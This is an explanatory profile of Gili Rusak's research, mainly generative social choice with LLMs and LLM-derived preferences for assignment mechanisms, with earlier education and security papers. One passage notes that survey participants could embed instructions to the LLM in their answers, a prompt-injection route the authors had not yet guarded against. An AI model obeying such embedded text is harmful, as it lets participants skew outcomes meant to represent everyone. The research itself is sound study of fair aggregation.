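# Gili Rusak: education, research and published views on AI and markets

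## Who is Gili Rusak, and how did the research begin?

Gili Rusak is a computer scientist and doctoral student at Harvard University who studies markets, collective decisions and how AI might change both. Before Harvard, Rusak earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Stanford University and published on subjects as varied as a programming app for young children, teenagers on Twitter, ad blockers, malicious code and exams that resist copying. The Harvard work is mostly narrower. Rusak and co-authors have studied how a few statements can represent the opinions of a large group, how to assign people to roles based on what they write about their preferences, and what may happen to markets when software does the shopping and bargaining.

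### The field and its terms

Most of this later work belongs to economics and computation, which uses methods from economics and computer science to study markets, voting and other collective decisions. An economist designing an auction wants to know how bidders will behave and whether the goods will go to the people who value them most. A computer scientist also wants to know how long it takes to work out the winners and how much each bidder must tell the auctioneer first, since either can make an auction impractical. David Parkes, one of Rusak's advisers, has worked on both problems since his 2001 doctoral thesis on combinatorial auctions, in which people can bid on bundles of goods as well as single items (Parkes, 2026). With 20 items for sale there are 2<sup>20</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575, possible bundles, too many for a bidder to price one by one.

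Social choice is the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision, for example by voting. This can be difficult even with three voters and three options. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Although each voter's ranking is consistent, the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred a different one.

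A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report into an outcome, such as an assignment of people to jobs. Participants may lie if it helps them, so designers look for rules under which honesty is the best strategy. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders who know what the item is worth to them gain nothing by bidding less than that, because their bid determines whether they win, but not the price they pay.

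In many mechanisms, people report only how they rank their options, not how strongly they prefer one to another. Cardinal utility captures both by assigning a number to how much a person values each option. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer the morning shift to the evening one. Ana values the two shifts at 10 and 9, and Ben values them at 10 and 1. The total value is 19 if Ben gets the morning shift but only 11 if Ana does. This sum is meaningful only if Ana and Ben use the same scale, and either of them can inflate a number to get the morning shift.

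Preference elicitation means finding out what people want in a form that a mechanism can use. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) argue that many attractive designs see little use because people find it laborious to supply this data. They use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from text to read and write ordinary language, to turn a person's written description of their tastes into cardinal utilities.

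Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as autonomous software systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments to achieve goals for a principal, the person or firm the agent works for. For example, software that picks a phone contract, signs up and pays is an agent, while a chatbot that compares two contracts on request is an LLM answering a question.

### Codester, Twitter and Siena College

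Several of Rusak's earliest listed papers, from 2014, present Codester, an Android app that teaches basic programming to children in the first years of school. Rusak gave the reasons for building it in an abstract, *Come Code with Codester*. People who are introduced to computing by the sixth grade become more adept programmers, according to studies Rusak cited, but fewer than 10% of elementary school pupils in the United States were introduced to it at all, and most teaching tools were aimed at older learners. Rusak also cited a forecast that within a decade there would be a million more technology jobs than computer science students to fill them.

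The app runs on a phone or tablet. Children write code in a visual programming language made of arrows and symbols, according to Siena College's *Computer Science Faculty Assist Student in Creating Award Winning App*, so a six-year-old doesn't have to deal with the spelling and punctuation of an ordinary programming language. Both Rusak and the college called the app one of the first of its kind on Android.

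Rusak was studying at Siena College in New York State at the time. The author's note in *On the Road with Codester* (Rusak, 2014), a twelve-page paper for an engineering education conference in Indianapolis in June 2014, describes Rusak as an undergraduate taking classes in computer science and mathematics. Siena College says Rusak studied there for two years, but Rusak lists no degree from Siena. Darren Lim co-wrote two further publications on the app, a journal article and a conference abstract. According to the college, the project also won several cash awards and a paid trip to CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Switzerland. Rusak's own list of honours includes second place in a 2014 student research competition in computer science education.

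Rusak wrote the other 2014 study, on how teenagers communicate on Twitter, alone. A Twitter user can follow another without being followed back, whereas a Facebook friendship is always mutual. Researchers can draw Twitter users as points and follows as arrows, then count how many arrows reach each point or how often a follow is returned. In slides on the study, Rusak set out to measure such statistical properties in closely related teenage communities, comparing two groups of about 200 from different school districts. The slides placed the work between computer science, mathematics and sociology. Twitter suited the study because its data were publicly available.

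Rusak's early work also includes a pure mathematics paper, written with M. Javaheri and published in a number theory journal, on polynomials that are "transitive" modulo an integer. A polynomial is transitive modulo *n* if applying it repeatedly to a whole number, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time, eventually produces every possible remainder. With *n* = 4 and starting from 0, the polynomial *x* + 1 produces 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it is transitive, while *x* + 2 alternates between 0 and 2 and never reaches 1 or 3.

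### Stanford

Rusak specialised in artificial intelligence and theory at Stanford. Rusak's personal home page gives no dates for the two degrees, but the dates of the teaching and awards indicate the period. Rusak led sections of an introductory programming course from autumn 2016, then taught on the mathematical foundations of computing in summer 2019 and on probability for computer scientists in four terms from spring 2019 to spring 2020, with a related problem-solving class that autumn. Stanford gave Rusak its President's Award for Academic Excellence in 2017. In 2019 Rusak was elected to two honour societies, Phi Beta Kappa and Tau Beta Pi, and received an honourable mention from the Computing Research Association. Rusak also interned at Google Brain, on the team behind the machine-learning software TensorFlow, and at Snap and Bank of America Merrill Lynch.

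Rusak's research in these years covered several topics. A 2016 short paper with Danae Metaxa-Kakavouli, Jaime Teevan and Michael Bernstein, on how the web overrepresents uncommon experiences, won a best short paper award at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. With Mark Sabini, a frequent partner on student projects, Rusak worked on sharpening low-resolution images and on "outpainting", or extending a picture beyond its edges. The outpainting project won the best poster award in Stanford's deep learning course. It used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one is trained to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Sabini, Rusak and Brad Ross also studied crop yield predictions based on satellite images.

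Rusak published two papers on computer security at the same large conference, a year apart. The 2018 paper, three pages long and written with Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly, concerns PowerShell, a Microsoft scripting language for administering computers. Attackers like PowerShell because Windows machines already have it, and they can disguise a harmful script by renaming its parts or scrambling its text, so that a filter that searches for known phrases misses it. The three applied deep learning to the script's abstract syntax tree, a diagram of its grammar that shows how commands are nested and what each acts on. The tree is useful because its shape stays the same when a variable is renamed.

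In the 2019 paper, Florian Tramèr, Pascal Dupré, Rusak, Giancarlo Pellegrino and Dan Boneh studied security from the attacker's side. Most ad blockers work from lists of web addresses and fragments of page code known to carry advertising, but a perceptual ad blocker recognises advertisements by sight. Image classifiers have a well-known weakness in that small changes to a picture, which a person may hardly notice, can change the classifier's answer. The researchers used that weakness against perceptual ad blockers, and subtitled the 2018 preprint "Defeating Perceptual Ad-Blocking". The blocker is at a disadvantage because a publisher can take its time testing altered advertisements against it, while the blocker has to judge each one as the page loads.

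Then the pandemic moved teaching online, and instructors could no longer supervise exams in person. Rusak, who was teaching probability in spring 2020, wrote two papers on the problem with Lisa Yan. The first was a case study that year on randomised exams, and the second was a 2021 paper on "unique exams" at the main American conference on computer science education. If students receive different versions of an exam, they gain little by sharing answers. One student might have to find the chance of at least one six in four rolls of a die (about 52%) and the next student the chance in five rolls (about 60%). Both questions test the same reasoning but have different answers. The later paper's title mentions both integrity and fairness. Fairness is the harder part, because a version that happens to be more difficult penalises the students who get it.

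These papers belong to education and security research, though in retrospect they may hint at Rusak's later interest in mechanisms. An exam sets rules that people may want to get around, and so, in a way, does an ad blocker. This connection would have been harder to notice in 2020.

### Harvard and a change of advisers

Rusak appears to have begun a doctorate in computer science in autumn 2022. No source gives the date, but it can be inferred from two of Parkes's student lists, which list Rusak as a "G2", or second-year graduate student, in April 2024 and as a fifth-year student in September 2026. The September 2026 entry is the latest dated evidence of Rusak's position. It is under current students and doesn't include a dissertation title or first job, which Parkes gives for students who have finished or are about to.

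The sources list different advisers for Rusak, probably because they date from different years. An undated page from Harvard's EconCS Group, made up of researchers in economics and computer science, lists Parkes and Ariel Procaccia. The page probably describes the group in autumn 2022, because it includes students who started that September and a postdoctoral researcher who left that December. By October 2025 Rusak was naming Parkes and John Horton as advisers. A year later Parkes still counted Rusak among the Harvard students but added that Horton, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the primary adviser.

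Most likely, Horton replaced Procaccia some time between late 2022 and October 2025, and either became the main supervisor then or already was. This is inferred from the dates, and none of the people involved has given a reason in these listings. The arrangement with MIT was not unusual for the group, since Parkes and Horton also jointly supervised Kehang Zhu, whose dissertation is on LLMs in strategic settings.

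Parkes, one of Rusak's two current advisers, is a computer scientist known for the design of auctions and other mechanisms, and has been dean of Harvard's engineering school since October 2023. Horton, the other adviser, is an economist at MIT's Sloan School of Management who studies online markets. He was staff economist at the freelancing site oDesk from 2011 to 2013 and has written on LLMs as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. He also co-founded the AI company Expected Parrot and has been a member of an economic advisory council at the AI developer Anthropic since 2025.

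Rusak's home page lists no papers after 2021, and Rusak refers readers to Google Scholar for the full list. An online bibliography, *Gili Rusak*, adds two papers from 2024. One of them, the preprint "Generalized Group Data Attribution", is outside economics. Data attribution means tracing what an AI model does back to the examples it learned from. The most direct way is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes, which takes a million rounds of training for a million examples. Sorting the examples into groups of a thousand reduces this to a thousand rounds, but shows only which group mattered.

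The other 2024 paper, "Generative Social Choice", is about how a few statements can represent the views of many people. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists seven authors: Sara Fish, Paul Gölz, Parkes, Procaccia, Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich. Parkes and Procaccia are the advisers from the older group page. Rusak wrote the study of written tastes, dated April 2025, with Benjamin Manning and Horton, who also co-wrote *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AI agents in markets. Neither Parkes nor Procaccia is an author of either 2025 paper.

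## How can a few statements fairly represent what many people think?

Most of social choice theory assumes a list of options, such as the candidates in an election. A council that asks a thousand residents to write down what they think about traffic has no such list. The residents raise different problems in different words, and the sentence that best represents them may be one that nobody wrote. Online platforms such as Polis partly solve this problem by letting participants submit statements and vote on one another's, but the platforms can choose only from the submitted statements.

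In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2024) treated every possible statement as a candidate. People can't vote on them all, so the researchers used an LLM to write promising statements and predict how much each participant would agree with them. The seven authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much Rusak contributed. They released the paper in 2023 and presented it at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in July 2024. The *Rusak, Gili* publication list on Parkes's website also includes a 2026 version in the *Journal of the ACM*.

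Proving anything about an LLM is hard because nobody can be sure in advance what it will write. Fish and colleagues therefore designed a selection procedure and proved that it produces fair results if the LLM answers two kinds of query perfectly. They then tested how well a real LLM answers those queries. If a better model replaces it, the proof still holds and only the tests need repeating.

### Two queries and a fairness condition

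Suppose there are *n* people and room for *k* statements. The discriminative query, DISC(*i*, α), estimates how much person *i* would agree with statement α. A perfect estimate equals the person's true rating, *u<sub>i</sub>*(α), a cardinal utility.

The generative query, GEN(*S*, *r*), is a request for a new statement whose *r*-th highest rating within a group *S* is as high as possible. If *r* is 20, for example, a statement is scored by its 20th-highest rating, so it scores well only if at least 20 people rate it highly. As *r* increases, the best statement tends to shift from a pointed one that a few people love to a compromise.

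The chosen statements form a slate. If a slate has five statements for 100 people, any 20 people who agree with each other have a reasonable claim to one of them. Balanced justified representation (BJR) makes this idea precise. A slate *W* satisfies BJR if there is a way to assign each person *i* to a statement ω(*i*) in *W*, with the same number of people per statement (give or take one), so that no group *S*, statement α and rating level θ meet all of these conditions:

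- *S* contains at least *n*/*k* people.
- Everyone in *S* rates α at θ or higher.
- Everyone in *S* rates their assigned statement below θ.

The statement α can be any statement, including one nobody has thought of yet. That makes BJR demanding, but it protects only large groups. In the example of five statements for 100 people, BJR can hold even when 19 like-minded people are all unhappy.

The condition is "balanced" because each statement is assigned the same number of people. Suppose 90 of 100 people support a policy, 10 oppose it, and a slate of ten has five statements on each side. Everyone can find a statement they agree with, but a reader would think that opinion was evenly split. BJR rules this slate out because each statement has to represent ten people, so at least 40 supporters are assigned a statement against the policy, and ten would be enough for a justified complaint.

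### How Process 1 chooses a slate

Process 1, the paper's basic selection procedure, builds a slate one statement at a time. When *n*/*k* is a whole number, it works as follows:

1. Use the generative query to find the statement whose (*n*/*k*)-th highest rating among the remaining people is highest, and add it to the slate.
2. Use the discriminative query to find the *n*/*k* remaining people who like that statement most. Assign them to it and set them aside.
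3. Repeat with everyone else until the slate has *k* statements.

Take six people, a slate of two and, to keep things simple, only three possible statements:

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.17 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 |

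Each statement has to represent three people, so Process 1 compares third-highest ratings. These are 4 for A, 3 for B and 3 for C, so it picks A and sets aside persons 1, 2 and 3. Among the other three people, the third-highest rating is 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so it picks B.

Choosing the two highest averages would give A and C instead. Persons 4, 5 and 6 would then have a justified complaint, because all three rate B at 3 or more and none rates A or C above 2. B has the lowest average of A, B and C only because the other half of the group dislikes it.

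Process 1 always satisfies BJR. To see why, suppose a group of at least *n*/*k* people all rate some statement α at θ or higher. Process 1 eventually sets everyone aside, so there is a first round in which it sets aside a member of this group. At the start of that round, the whole group is still present, so α is available with at least *n*/*k* ratings of θ or higher. The generative query returns the best statement by this measure, so its statement also has at least *n*/*k* ratings of θ or higher. Everyone set aside in that round therefore rates their assigned statement at θ or higher. A complaint requires every member of the group to rate their assigned statement below θ, and at least one member doesn't, so the group has no complaint.

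### Why the size of the group matters

This argument holds only if the LLM can process information about everyone at once. That requirement was a constraint in 2023, because a prompt had to include enough about each person to predict their views, and models accepted only a limited amount of text.

Fish and colleagues proved that querying an LLM about small groups can miss a statement that everyone loves. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, but the generative query can handle only 16 people at a time. There might be one statement that all 100 love and, for every possible set of 16 people, another that only those 16 love. Both are equally good for those 16, so the LLM may keep returning the narrow ones. Five narrow statements cover at most 80 people, which leaves at least 20 who would all prefer the popular one. Queries about 20 people would be large enough in principle, but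 the obvious method is to try every group of 20, and there are about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> such groups.

Real opinions are probably more regular than that, because people who agree on one question tend to agree on related ones. Most arbitrary sets of people therefore have no statement that appeals only to them. Fish and colleagues measured this with the VC-dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. Here it is the size *d* of the largest set of people in which every subset has some statement that all its members rate above a certain level and everyone else in the set rates below it. If *d* is finite, a modified procedure can give the LLM a random sample of people in each round. The required sample size is at most proportional to *k*<sup>4</sup>(*d* + log(*k*/δ)), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure.

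This formula doesn't include the number of participants, so a national consultation would need no larger a sample than a city's. However, lengthening the slate from five statements to ten multiplies the sample by at least 16.

### Testing GPT-4 on the two queries

For the discriminative query, the researchers used the base model of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained on human feedback. They gave it a participant's written answers and that person's ratings of five example statements, then asked it to predict the rating of a sixth. Ratings ran from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("perfectly"), according to how well a statement captured the person's full opinion. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so equal chances of a 3 and a 4 gave a prediction of 3.5.

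They made 600 such predictions, six for each of 100 participants. Most were within one step of the true rating, but they bunched towards the middle of the scale. Bunching does little harm, because squeezing the whole scale doesn't change Process 1's choices if the ratings stay in the same order. Random errors are more serious because they can change that order.

The generative query was harder. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a statement in a single prompt, the result depended on the wording and on the order of the participants. The model also gave too little weight to how many people the statement had to please, and with large groups it produced bland text. So the researchers had it write several candidates for different subgroups and used the discriminative query to choose among them. The most reliable method was to pick a participant at random, find the people GPT-4 predicted would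 agree with that person, and write a statement for them. The evidence for this is partly circular, because GPT-4 was predicting how people would rate its own statements, and only ratings from people could show whether those predictions were right.

### The survey on chatbot personalisation

In November 2023 the researchers surveyed 100 US residents about how far chatbots should adapt their answers to individual users. The participants were chosen to reflect the population by age, gender and race. They answered four questions in their own words and rated six example statements. Process 1 then produced a slate of five statements. OpenAI helped to fund the work through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme.

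Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data. The other was that personalisation should never lead a chatbot to give false or misleading information. The researchers hadn't expected so much repetition, so they read the responses and labelled them by hand. Of the 100 participants, 72 had raised privacy, data security or user control, which is reasonably close to these themes' 80% share of the slate. Another 16 had mentioned truthfulness but none of those themes.

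A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the total rating was as high as possible. Seventy-five people said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly". Nobody preferred another statement on the slate to their own. A violation of BJR was also unlikely in this sample, because 20 of the 25 people who had not given the top rating would have had to agree on a better statement.

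The result of 93 out of 100 is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because people had five chances to find a statement they liked and few object to privacy. The survey didn't include a rival slate, so it can't show how much of the approval was due to Process 1. A slate with five versions of "protect users' privacy" might have done nearly as well. The slate also left out some views held by the seven people who felt less well represented. Four doubted that companies would honour users' privacy choices at all, and three thought the benefits of using all the available data might outweigh the risks.

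### A harder topic and less honest participants

Fish and colleagues later tried the process on abortion, a subject on which Americans disagree much more. This time they used GPT-4o. Of 100 participants, 84 said the slate represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels of a seven-level scale. Three statements supported broadly legal abortion, one opposed legal abortion in most cases, and one accepted abortion in cases such as rape, incest or danger to the mother's life.

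These proportions fit the people who supplied the opinions. When the researchers matched them to their favourite of five example statements, about 60 favoured one of the two that supported broadly legal abortion. The eight or so who favoured a limit after the first trimester got no statement of their own, which BJR allows because a group needs 20 people to claim one. GPT-4o, given the survey responses in a single prompt, wrote a slate with only two of the five statements supporting broadly legal abortion and the other three supporting three kinds of restriction. Its slate covered the range of positions, while Process 1 also reflected how many people held each.

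Neither study shows what happens when participants try to game the process. BJR applies to the opinions people report, and under Process 1 a person can get a better result by lying. Suppose four people rate three statements P = (4, 3, 0, 0), Q = (0, 4, 2, 0) and R = (0, 0, 1, 3), and the slate has room for two. If everyone is honest, Process 1 picks P and then R, and the second person gets P, which they rated 3. If that person pretends to rate P at 0, Process 1 picks Q first, and they get the statement they rated 4. Survey participants also wrote text, but they could disparage their second choice there too.

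A cruder attack is to write instructions to the LLM into a survey answer, and Fish and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet protected the process against this. They also threw out nine submissions across the two abortion samples because they suspected the participants of using an LLM to write their answers. One participant had pasted in a notice that they had reached the limit of their free GPT-4o plan.

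Even if participants are honest, people may not accept a summary if they can't see how the LLM produced it. Fish and colleagues thought this might be the biggest challenge. They suggested that participants could propose statements alongside the LLM and vote on them in each round. That would make the process easier to trust, but harder to run with many people.

### Word budgets, inaccurate answers and single statements

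The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), again addresses the gap between perfect queries and real ones. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. Two of its three authors worked on the original paper, but Rusak is not an author of the sequel. With 80 people and 160 words, each person in effect controls two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. The process can divide the words among a few long statements or many short ones.

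They also allowed for mistakes by the LLM, with a fairness guarantee that weakens gradually as its answers get worse. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, and the statements the LLM writes attract at least 80% as many supporters as the best possible statement would, the guarantee rules out a complaint only if the group is at least 25% larger than normally required and every member is more than two levels worse off. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no procedure can improve on two levels in the worst case. Two levels is a lot on a scale from 0 to 4, and GPT-4's errors in the chatbot survey were often about one level. In simulations, however, the slates were much fairer than the worst case.

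Boehmer and colleagues built a system, PROSE, and tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its slates received average ratings of 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four alternative methods. PROSE's advantage was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons.

But GPT-4o gave these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than the original surveys. The researchers used a different prompt for the evaluation than for PROSE's own predictions, so that PROSE wasn't judged by those same predictions. The two prompts' ratings correlated only weakly, which makes the check more independent but also means that at least one set of ratings was probably a poor guide to what people think.

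Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, objected to a more basic assumption. Fish and colleagues asked an LLM for the statement that best met a goal, and their proofs assumed that it found one. Blair and Larson argued that, in practice, the LLM chooses which trade-offs to make and which parts of people's opinions to emphasise, which gives it some control over the agenda. Rusak was not involved in this paper either.

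Their alternative builds a single consensus statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM reads each participant's opinion and estimates how likely that person would be to choose each possible next token. One version of the method produces a lottery, which assigns probabilities to complete statements, with a proof that no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some members better off and none worse off. Most consultations need one statement, so Blair and Larson also searched for the text that was best for the least satisfied person, though the search was not guaranteed to find it.

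The search did well on their measure of the worst-off person's agreement, but it was designed to optimise that measure. They compared the LLM's estimates with real ratings from 42 people in an abortion dataset that Fish and colleagues collected. The correlation was fairly low, but it rose when the LLM saw more of what each person had written. For now, they recommended using the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

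*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a related fairness condition to choose a short list of AI responses to a prompt. The condition explicitly gives larger groups a claim to several places on the list. With 100 people and five places, a group of 40 can object if they all rate an omitted response at or above some level, but none of them rates more than one of the chosen responses that highly.

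## Can AI turn written descriptions of taste into better assignments?

If an LLM can predict how much someone will agree with a statement, it might also predict how much they would like a job. Rusak and colleagues tested this in 2025 as a way to make it easier for people to report their preferences. Someone choosing among 50 jobs would have 1,225 pairs to compare, but they can write a description of their tastes in a few minutes, and an LLM can apply it to every job.

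The paper's example is a person who loves crisp, tart fruit and avoids fruit with pits. From that description, an LLM can rank an apple above a banana, a banana above a cherry, and a cherry above a date, which the person never mentioned. Shahidi and colleagues later listed making people's preferences easier to elicit as one way AI agents could make new market designs feasible.

### Why strength of preference matters

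A simple way to assign roles is random serial dictatorship, in which people take turns in random order, each choosing their favourite remaining role. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, because a person's ranking affects only which of the remaining roles they get. But the method doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one role to another.

In 1979, two economists published the Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism, which gives everyone an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each role. If a role costs 2, a 50% chance of it costs 1. The designer looks for prices at which the chances people buy add up to 100% for each role, then holds a lottery with those chances.

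Suppose three people all rank roles a, b and c in that order, but the third likes b much more than the other two do:

| Person | Utility of a, b, c | Expected utility, random order | Chances bought under Hylland-Zeckhauser | Expected utility, Hylland-Zeckhauser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 50% a, 50% c | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 50% a, 50% c | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.6 | 100% b | 0.8 |

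If people choose in random order, everyone has a one-in-three chance of each role, so persons 1 and 2 each have an expected utility of (1 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.4. Under Hylland-Zeckhauser, each person has a budget of 1, and the prices of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0. Persons 1 and 2 prefer a half chance of a, worth 0.5, to b for certain, worth 0.2. Person 3 prefers b for certain. All three do better than in random order, but finding this gain requires cardinal utilities because their rankings are identical.

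Everyone could also have bought a one-third chance of each role, which costs (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, so nobody does worse than in an equal lottery. Adding up Ana's and Ben's utilities for shifts required them to use the same scale. This mechanism doesn't, because each person's numbers affect only their own spending.

More than one set of prices may work. Prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0 also balance this market, but then persons 1 and 2 expect only 0.4 each and person 3 expects 0.85. In a small market, people may gain by misreporting their utilities, because one person's report can change the prices.

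### From a paragraph to a set of utilities

Rusak and Manning contributed equally to the study and put their names in random order. They recruited participants on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and got usable data from 781 of them. Manning, like Horton, has a financial interest in Expected Parrot.

Participants first wrote advice for a friend who would pick Prolific tasks for them, covering what to look for and what to avoid. One wanted tasks that worked on a phone and took less than 25 minutes. Another ruled out anything that needed a webcam or microphone. A third avoided tasks about animals because one such task had shown upsetting material without warning.

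Participants then ranked 50 realistic tasks, such as a memory test, a political survey and a route-planning exercise. The tasks took 5 to 45 minutes and paid $12 to $15 an hour. They could earn a bonus if their description fitted their ranking. Finally, they applied for a single task. If several people applied for the same one, a random draw would decide who got it and the others would get nothing. Only 23% applied for the task they had ranked first, which suggests that many were trying to avoid competition.

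The researchers converted each description into cardinal utilities in three steps:

1. They gave the participant's top-ranked task a utility of 1.
2. They asked an LLM which task fitted the description worst and gave that task a utility of 0.
3. For every other task, they asked the LLM to imagine a gamble that gives the participant their favourite task with probability *p* and their least favourite otherwise. The task's utility is the *p* at which the participant would be equally happy with the task or the gamble.

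If *p* is 0.7, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the task's utility is also 0.7. These utilities suit Hylland-Zeckhauser, which also uses probabilities. They don't come from the text alone, because the participant's own ranking sets the top of the scale.

The LLM rated the tasks in small batches because it sometimes returned the wrong number of utilities for a long list. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes a more serious version of this problem, in which an LLM that had to rank too many statements at once could produce nearly the same ranking for very different people, such as the order in which the statements appeared in the prompt. An LLM can evaluate one more option with few extra resources, but like people, it can struggle with long lists.

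### Unfinished rankings

The participants' rankings were a poor standard for judging the LLM. Most people moved their favourites to the top, and some moved a few dislikes to the bottom, but they left many tasks near their random starting positions. Sorting a shuffled list of 50 takes at least about 39 moves on average, but the participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. MBA students also left lists partly unsorted when they ranked 31 company projects, although they had days to decide and would spend a semester on the project they were assigned.

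Rusak and colleagues concluded that participants hadn't revealed their full preferences. Some may have been indifferent between the tasks in the middle, in which case the unfinished sorting did them little harm.

The LLM's order was much closer to the participants' rankings than random orders were. It was also closer for participants who had made more moves, with a correlation of −0.38 between the number of moves and disagreement. The researchers inferred that unfinished rankings make the LLM look less accurate than it is. That is plausible, but people who put more effort into ranking may also have written better descriptions.

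Random order is an easy standard to beat, because many people like short, well-paid tasks and an LLM can guess that without reading about anyone. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, even though the model was asked for its own choice. A stricter test of the taste descriptions would give the LLM a stranger's description and measure how much worse it did.

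### Which assignments did people prefer?

For a better test, Rusak and colleagues asked participants to choose between actual assignments. They first simulated two markets of 50 people for each participant. The crowded (or "congested") market grouped the participant with the 49 others whose rankings were most similar to theirs, and the uncrowded market with the 49 whose rankings were most different. In each market, the researchers ran random serial dictatorship on the participants' rankings, Hylland-Zeckhauser on the LLM's utilities, and the single-application game on the tasks people had applied for.

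In the uncrowded simulations, random serial dictatorship did slightly better than Hylland-Zeckhauser, because most people could have their first choice anyway. In crowded markets, Hylland-Zeckhauser gave more people a task near the top of their list, whether the researchers judged by the LLM's utilities or by the participants' rankings. The rankings are the more convincing check, because Hylland-Zeckhauser used the LLM's utilities to make the assignments.

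Two days after the ranking exercise, 704 participants returned. The researchers randomly assigned each to the crowded or uncrowded condition and showed them the task each mechanism had given them, without saying which mechanism had produced which task. In the uncrowded condition, about 45% chose the task from the single-application game and about 35% chose the one from random serial dictatorship, which leaves about 20% for Hylland-Zeckhauser. In the crowded condition, the game's share fell to about 30% and Hylland-Zeckhauser's rose substantially, but random serial dictatorship was the most popular.

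The LLM-based method became more competitive when many people wanted the same tasks, but a method that needs no LLM still came first. The paper's abstract goes further than these results support, stating that participants in crowded markets preferred LLM-generated matches to simpler alternatives. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.001), as were the differences among the three shares in the crowded condition (p = 0.017). The paper also gives 0.017 as the test statistic for the latter, presumably a misprint, since a statistic of about 8 would match that p-value.

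It is also hard to tell how much the LLM contributed. Random serial dictatorship used people's rankings and Hylland-Zeckhauser used the LLM's utilities, so both the mechanism and the source of the preferences differed. Running random serial dictatorship on the LLM's rankings as well would have helped separate the two effects.

The choice also made the single-application game look better than it was, because participants saw the task they had won but not the risk of winning nothing. That risk had made the game perform badly in the simulations. In the few cases where the game had given them nothing, participants chose from the other tasks.

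Rusak and colleagues expect the LLM to help most when people must choose among middling options, but their experiment seldom forced people to do so. Even in the crowded condition, 67% of participants saw at least one task from their own top ten, the part of the list they had sorted most carefully.

### Taste-as-Program and longer lists

Manning's résumé lists a paper in progress by the same three researchers, "Taste-as-Program: Scalable Preference Elicitation with Artificial Intelligence". The title echoes the 2025 paper's idea that a description of someone's tastes works like a program that can rank any set of options. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) starts from the similar view that people have preferences over the features of things rather than over the things themselves.

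*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (Imas and Krishnan, 2026) describes new work by Manning, Rusak and Horton that is probably this paper, but doesn't give its title. Participants wrote a few paragraphs about what they wanted in a job, then ranked between 10 and 100 options, depending on the condition. As the lists grew, people's effort levelled off and the quality of their choices became unstable. The LLM could keep applying the same description at almost no extra cost, and its matches had a larger advantage in crowded markets.

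The first experiment showed that people left a list of 50 unfinished, but it did not show that longer lists made the problem worse. Varying the length of the list addresses this. If people stop after about 20 moves, they can sort ten options thoroughly but will leave most of a list of 100 unsorted. The essay gives no figures for the comparison, so it is unclear how long a list must be before the LLM does better than the person.

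Imas and Krishnan found that in their own simulated market, most of the benefit came from the LLM reading free text rather than asking follow-up questions. This is encouraging for a method that relies on a single description, but the result may depend on how they prompted the LLM. In the earlier *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues had the model ask people about preferences they struggle to state precisely.

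### Liang's case against AI representations

Searching a longer list is useful only if the AI represents the person accurately. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, used dating as the main example and showed that errors in this representation can outweigh the benefits of a much wider search.

In Liang's model, each person is a point with *k* coordinates, one for each attribute that matters, such as sense of humour or attitude to religion. People closer together are better matches, and everyone is within distance 1 of the searcher. The searcher can meet *m* random people and choose the closest. Alternatively, an AI platform can create a "clone" of each person by adding a random error to every coordinate, then choose the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's.

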